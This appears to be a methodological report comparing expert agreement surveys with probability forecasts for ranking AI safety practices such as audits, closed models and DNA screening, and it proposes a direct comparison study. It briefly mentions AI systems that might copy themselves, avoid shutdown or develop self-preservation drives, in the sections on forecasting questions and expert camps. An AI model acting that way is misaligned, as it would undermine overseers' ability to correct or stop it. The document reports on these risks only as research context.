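Researchers can score forecasters on questions that resolve soon and give more weight to those who do well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It cites a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015, which showed that organisers can identify unusually accurate forecasters by tracking their results. According to the paper, whether this works for questions about the distant future is still an open problem.

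The Forecasting Research Institute scored everyone in the Active Site panel on 12 questions with known answers and picked out the top 15 people, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, and it fell to 0.10% after they saw the results. Selecting the best forecasters did little to reduce the disagreement, since their quartiles were still 0.01% and 0.725%.

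Shorter-term questions may not be informative enough to settle a dispute about catastrophe. Participants in the *Roots of Disagreement* project looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates, or one percentage point out of 20.

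Scoring forecasts of how well the safeguard itself works would help more in judging a risk shift. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests using randomized trials to test parts of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. An expert's estimate for screening DNA orders, for example, depends on the share of suspicious orders she expects it to catch. Researchers could ask her for that share, send harmless test orders to companies that screen and companies that don't, and compare the results with her forecast. If she expected screening to catch 90% and it caught 40%, she would need to revise her risk shift too. The trial wouldn't show how often attackers would find another route, so that part of her estimate would remain a judgement.

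### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring can be used without knowing the outcome. The organisers reward each forecaster for predicting what other forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. The method suits estimates of changes in risk unusually well, because a second panel can estimate the risk both with and without audits, even though only one of the two will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in a study of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

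They doubt that it works for AI catastrophes, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth and a published median gives everyone an easy number to aim for. It also penalizes people for using knowledge that others don't have. Suppose an expert has good reason to think that audits would cut a 2% risk to 1%, but expects the other panel to say 1.8%. She will score best by writing 1.8%.

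Skill at predicting colleagues' answers may also be unrelated to a person's own views. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about possible computers with subjective experience, tested whether participants' accuracy in predicting their own group's answers correlated with their views on the subject. Only four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, when two or three would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Selecting only the best predictors would therefore have changed the survey's results little.

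### Reporting the whole distribution

The easiest remedy is to publish every expert's pair of answers, or at least the quartiles of the individual risk shifts and the number of experts who expect no change. Suppose all ten members of one panel say that audits would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, while in another panel five say 0.4 points and five say zero. Both panels have a mean and median of 0.2 points, but only the second has a dispute that a trial of audits might resolve.

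Researchers can also test how much the result changes when they vary an uncertain input. If a safeguard looks worthwhile at every plausible value, not knowing the true value matters less.

A median is least helpful when experts fall into separate camps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found two camps among its 111 respondents. One saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Members of the first might expect audits to barely change the risk because they think it is already low, and some in the second might expect the same because they think audits can't contain such a system. These people would appear to agree if only the size of the shifts were published, so researchers also need to publish respondents' baseline estimates and reasons.

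## Do the two methods favour the same practices?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether the two methods favour the same practices. Such a study would ask one group of experts both whether AI developers should adopt a set of safety practices and how much each practice would change a defined risk. We can only loosely compare separate surveys of different experts. Researchers in economics and medicine have run more direct tests on other subjects, and what experts endorsed often differed from what their numerical estimates favoured.

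### Closed models in two surveys

Keeping powerful models closed, or proprietary, is the best candidate for a comparison within AI safety. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, seven of 51 respondents (13.7%) disagreed that labs should open-source powerful models only if they can show that it is safe enough. Only two of the 50 statements drew more disagreement. In the epidemic study by Williams and colleagues, a requirement to keep frontier models proprietary was part of the package that the median specialist expected to cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline.

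The forecast covers closed models, jailbreaking safeguards and DNA screening as a package, without a separate estimate for closed models. This is partly why the two results don't show that experts are lukewarm about a practice that would work well. In the 2023 survey, the closest item to jailbreaking safeguards was safety restrictions on how people use a model, which had a mean score of 1.8, and no respondent disagreed with it. If most of the forecast reduction in risk comes from those safeguards and the screening, the two surveys are consistent.

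The wording differs too. The 2023 statement lets a lab release a model openly after showing that this is safe enough, while the epidemic study assumed that all frontier models had to be proprietary. Some people who accepted the 2023 statement would surely reject the stricter rule, so a survey about that rule might have found more disagreement.

The epidemic study also covered only one kind of disaster, while respondents in 2023 could consider anything that mattered to them. Someone might expect keeping models closed to prevent epidemics but still oppose it because it leaves a few companies with too much power. The panels also had different expertise, one mainly in AI and the other mainly in biology. The surveys were more than a year and a half apart, and AI models improved a great deal in that time.

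Even without these differences, one practice would not be enough to show whether the methods rank practices differently. That would require survey scores and separate risk estimates for at least two practices. The statement about open-sourcing had a mean of 1.3, only slightly below the survey's average of 1.39, so on balance both panels viewed closed models favourably.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues asked one panel two kinds of question, though about risks rather than practices. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be and chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks (chosen by 26.8%) and power centralization (23.5%) were near the top of both rankings. But overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth by concern and 20th by severity, and competitive dynamics was among the top risks by severity but not among the five that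 experts chose most often. The rankings may differ partly because the experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about but could choose their top concerns from all 24. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts cared about things that the severity scale left out.

### Economists who gave both answers

The closest match to the missing study is about economic policy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about six policies that the US government could adopt as AI advances. Respondents said whether the government should implement each policy and estimated its effect on economic growth and on the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The instructions were to estimate each effect in isolation and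 ignore the conditions under which a government might adopt the policy, which helps to avoid confusing "if audits are adopted" with "if audits were imposed".

The table shows the economists' answers, with median effects for 2030 in percentage points.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Chance of adoption by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 19.9% | +0.1 | +0.5 | 10% |
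| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 17.6% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | 55.8% | 17.0% | +0.3 | 0 | 15% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 38.2% | 0 | −2 | 0.4% |
| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 45.9% | 0 | 0 | 6.6% |
| Guaranteed government job | 13.7% | 56.8% | 0 | +1 | 0.8% |

Economists' support for the policies did not match the effects they forecast. The median economist expected neither unemployment insurance nor the electricity tax to affect either outcome, yet twice as many economists supported the insurance as the tax. The job guarantee had the largest expected benefit for participation but by far the least support.

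A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The rankings in the table give a correlation of 0.54 between support and the effect on growth, and −0.09 between support and the effect on participation. With only six policies, either figure could easily be due to chance.

Groups of respondents that expected a larger effect were not always more supportive either. AI experts expected the Manhattan Project to add 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points to growth, depending on how fast AI progresses, while economists expected 0.2 or 0.3. But only 34.6% of the AI experts supported the project, compared with 55.8% of the economists. Karger and colleagues suggest the AI experts may have worried about government priorities crowding out more efficient private research. Some may also have thought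 AI was already moving fast enough.

The respondents' written comments help explain the gaps. Some economists valued unemployment insurance for stabilizing society, whatever its effect on growth. Opponents of the job guarantee called it "expensive make-work" that would draw people away from more productive jobs. These are reasonable grounds for supporting or opposing a policy, but neither forecast fully captures them.

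The gap might be smaller in AI safety. Growth and participation are only two of the things an economist cares about in a policy, whereas reducing risk is the main purpose of an audit or a red team. If AI safety experts care mostly about preventing catastrophes, their support for a practice should follow their risk estimates more closely. But practices also differ in cost, and experts disagree about the politics of some, such as closed models.

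### Doctors who gave both answers

*Expert panel assessment of appropriateness of abdominal aortic aneurysm surgery* (1998) tested the two methods on a medical decision. An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's largest artery, which can burst and kill the patient. Surgeons can repair it before it bursts, but the operation is itself dangerous. Nine experts rated how appropriate surgery would be in each of 120 scenarios, on a nine-point scale. They also estimated the probability that the patient would die within five years with surgery and without it.

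The researchers then sorted the scenarios by the experts' probabilities. They counted surgery as appropriate if it lowered the risk of death by more than 5 percentage points, equivocal if it lowered the risk by 0 to 5 points, and inappropriate if it raised the risk.

| | Inappropriate | Equivocal | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall ratings | 43% | 22% | 36% |
| Experts' probability estimates | 39% | 12% | 49% |

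The two methods often put the same scenario in different categories, even though the totals in the two rows look fairly similar. The researchers measured the match with kappa, a statistic that is 0 if two sets of classifications agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.28, which they describe as poor agreement. Given the totals in the table, the methods would match about 37% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.28 (if it is the standard version) means that they matched about 55% of the time.

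Similar totals like these can mislead people who compare AI surveys, because experts might favour most of the practices on a list under both methods but not the same ones.

According to the paper, the overall ratings seem to have included the experts' own views about how much different outcomes matter. A doctor who expects surgery to lower the risk of death by 6 points may still think this isn't worth a major operation for a frail patient. The researchers' choice of a 5-point cut-off must also explain some of the mismatch. If a doctor thinks a 3-point gain is enough to justify surgery, her rating and her estimate will fall into different categories even though she is consistent.

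The paper concludes that explicit estimates may be a better guide to when surgery is appropriate. That is plausible for survival, and the estimates would let patients decide how much they value survival. But the study compared the two methods only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the estimates matched what happened to patients.

Security researchers have also asked experts to compare policies for reducing the risk of a rare catastrophe. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* describes a survey of 151 people, including nuclear experts and superforecasters, about the chance of a major nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Of six policies, crisis-communication networks and fail-safe reviews scored highest for their potential to reduce the risk. If experts ranked AI safety practices in this way, researchers could compare the ranking with the agreement scores.

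### What each answer adds to a decision

If experts think an audit law would lower the chance of a $10 trillion loss from 2% to 1.8%, its expected benefit is 0.2% of $10 trillion, or $20 billion, before costs. On these figures, the law is worth passing if it costs $5 billion. If it costs $50 billion, it needs another justification, such as additional benefits or a willingness to pay extra for protection against the worst outcomes. An agreement score can't be used to estimate the expected benefit, because 98% of experts could endorse the law whether that benefit was $20 million or $200 billion.

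Agreement is more helpful for judging whether people will accept a rule. Here is a choice between two rules, with invented figures:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who endorse it | 60% | 98% |
| Reduction in the chance of a $10 trillion loss | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| Expected benefit | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Cost | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Net benefit if it takes effect | $16 billion | $1 billion |
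| Chance that it takes effect | 40% | 95% |
| Expected net benefit | $6.4 billion | $0.95 billion |

Rule A has a higher expected net benefit than rule B even though it is much less likely to take effect, and this would change only if its chance of taking effect fell below about 6%. A legislator who looked only at endorsement would still choose rule B. But acceptance can determine which rule is better when their net benefits are closer. If rule A reduced the risk by only 0.06 points, its net benefit once in effect would be $2 billion. With a 40% chance of taking effect, its expected net benefit would be $0.8 billion, less than rule B's.

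It is hard to infer from 60% endorsement that a rule has, say, a 40% chance of taking effect, because the experts in a survey are usually not the people who will vote on the rule or have to comply with it. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, nearly 72% of economists supported retraining, but their median estimate of the chance that the government would adopt it by the end of 2026 was 10%. Their estimate for the Manhattan Project was higher, at 15%, although fewer of them supported it. Researchers who want to know how likely a policy is to be adopted should also ask for that probability. The agreement score can still show which rules experts will object to, and legislators may hear those experts' opinions.

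Jason Abaluck, who co-wrote the economic survey, proposes basing AI regulation on probability estimates. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the lab carried on as planned. If the probability rose too high, the regulator would step in, most naturally by pausing development. The lab could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed low for a fixed period.

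This scheme is attractive because a regulator could act before a model has demonstrated a dangerous ability. Abaluck argues that conditional forecasts, if accurate, are a key input in working out when a costly precaution passes a cost-benefit test. The forecasting models would first have to perform well against human forecasters. In June 2026, Abaluck found that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public but still worse than superforecasters. Labs might hide information to avoid a pause, so the proposal includes audits of the information given to the forecasting models and penalties for concealment.

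But the probability of a disaster if development continues can be larger than the amount by which a pause would reduce it. If a pause costs $50 billion and would remove the whole risk of a $10 trillion loss, it is worthwhile once the risk passes 0.5%. If it would remove only a fifth of the risk, perhaps because developers in other countries carry on, the risk has to pass 2.5%. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of how different rules would change the risk are more relevant in principle. But these depend heavily on the details of each rule, so the proposal relies on simpler forecasts that can signal a need for action but "do not reveal the right action".

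Agreement surveys could help this scheme by producing a shortlist of responses that experts would find acceptable, so that the regulator has options ready in an emergency. They could also help set the level of risk that triggers a response. Abaluck says that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly demand immediate action, but leaves the exact threshold for separate analysis. Part of that analysis is a value judgement about how much risk is tolerable in exchange for the benefits of AI. Agreement surveys can measure people's views on this, though there is no obvious reason to ask only experts.

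### A study that would compare them directly

To compare the methods properly, researchers would need to recruit everyone from the same pool of experts and ask about the same practices in the same words. They could start with ten practices and describe each in a paragraph that specifies who must do what, from when, and what happens if they don't. The list should include the three parts of the epidemic study's package as separate practices. It should also include some practices that experts are likely to dispute, to avoid a ceiling effect.

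For each practice, there would be four separate questions:

| Question | Example for an audit law |
|---|---|
| Endorsement | How far do you agree that US law should require these audits? |
| Cost | How much would the law cost companies and the government each year? |
| Feasibility | What is the probability that the law is in force by 2028 and that all leading developers comply? |
| Risk | What is the probability of an attack that kills at least 10,000 people by the end of 2030 if the law is imposed and companies comply, and what is it if there is no such law? |

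The risk question assumes compliance so that doubts about compliance count only once, under feasibility. The researchers should repeat the question for two or three harms, since someone may endorse audits mainly to guard against cyberattacks and expect them to do little about epidemics. They should also ask respondents for their reasons, as Schuett and colleagues recommend for future research.

With 120 experts, the researchers could form three random groups of 40. The first would answer only the endorsement questions and the second only the risk questions. The third would answer all four kinds, with the questions and the practices in random order. This split is necessary because an expert who has just strongly endorsed audits may feel she ought to estimate that they reduce risk by a large amount. This can't happen in the first two groups, and the third lets researchers compare each expert's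 endorsements with her own estimates.

This would be far more demanding than the 11-minute survey of 2023. The survey by Karger and colleagues took eight hours on average, and they paid experts $100 an hour. At that rate, 120 experts would cost up to $96,000. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money, since only about 3% of the experts they contacted (147 of 4,866) completed the survey. The few who agree to such a long task may be unusual. Schuett and colleagues suggest widening the pool to include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

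The main result would be the rank correlation between endorsement and the risk shift. If no two practices tie, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

where n is the number of practices. Here is an invented example with five:

| Practice | Mean agreement | Rank | Median risk reduction | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
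| Audits | 1.8 | 1 | 0.10 points | 3 | 4 |
| Red teaming | 1.7 | 2 | 0.05 points | 4 | 4 |
| DNA screening | 1.4 | 3 | 0.30 points | 1 | 4 |
| Closed models | 0.9 | 4 | 0.20 points | 2 | 4 |
| Notifying other labs | 0.4 | 5 | 0.01 points | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − 96 ÷ 120 = 0.2. Both methods rank notifying other labs last, but their rankings otherwise have little in common. Five practices are too few to draw conclusions from. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a rank correlation above about 0.65 with ten practices, or above about 0.45 with 20.

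Researchers should also calculate the correlation for each expert in the third group, because averages can hide a close link. For example, half of the experts might expect audits to work and closed models to fail, while the other half expect the opposite. If all of them endorsed only what they expected to work, the two practices would get the same average endorsement and the same average estimated risk reduction. The averages would show no link, even though each expert's endorsements matched her estimates exactly.

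The possible results would have different implications:

- A strong positive correlation, such as 0.8, would mean that a cheap agreement survey can stand in for probability questions when someone only needs a rough order of similar practices. It still wouldn't give the size of any reduction.
- A correlation near zero would mean that a ranking by endorsement is no guide to a ranking by expected risk reduction. The answers about cost and feasibility might explain why. If experts withhold endorsement from effective practices because they are expensive, a legislator can weigh the cost herself. If neither cost nor feasibility explains the gap, the written reasons are the next place to look. Careless answers could also produce a correlation near zero, so the researchers should put a few questions to the same people again some weeks later.
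- A negative correlation would be the most worrying for anyone who sets priorities by agreement. It would mean that experts tend to endorse the practices that they expect to do least, perhaps because those practices are easy and nobody objects to them.

If the correlation were high when calculated from the third group's averages but low when calculated from the first two groups, the most likely explanation would be that people who answered both kinds of question adjusted their answers to look consistent. In that case, the separate groups would give the fairer comparison, and future studies should avoid asking the same person both kinds of question in one sitting.
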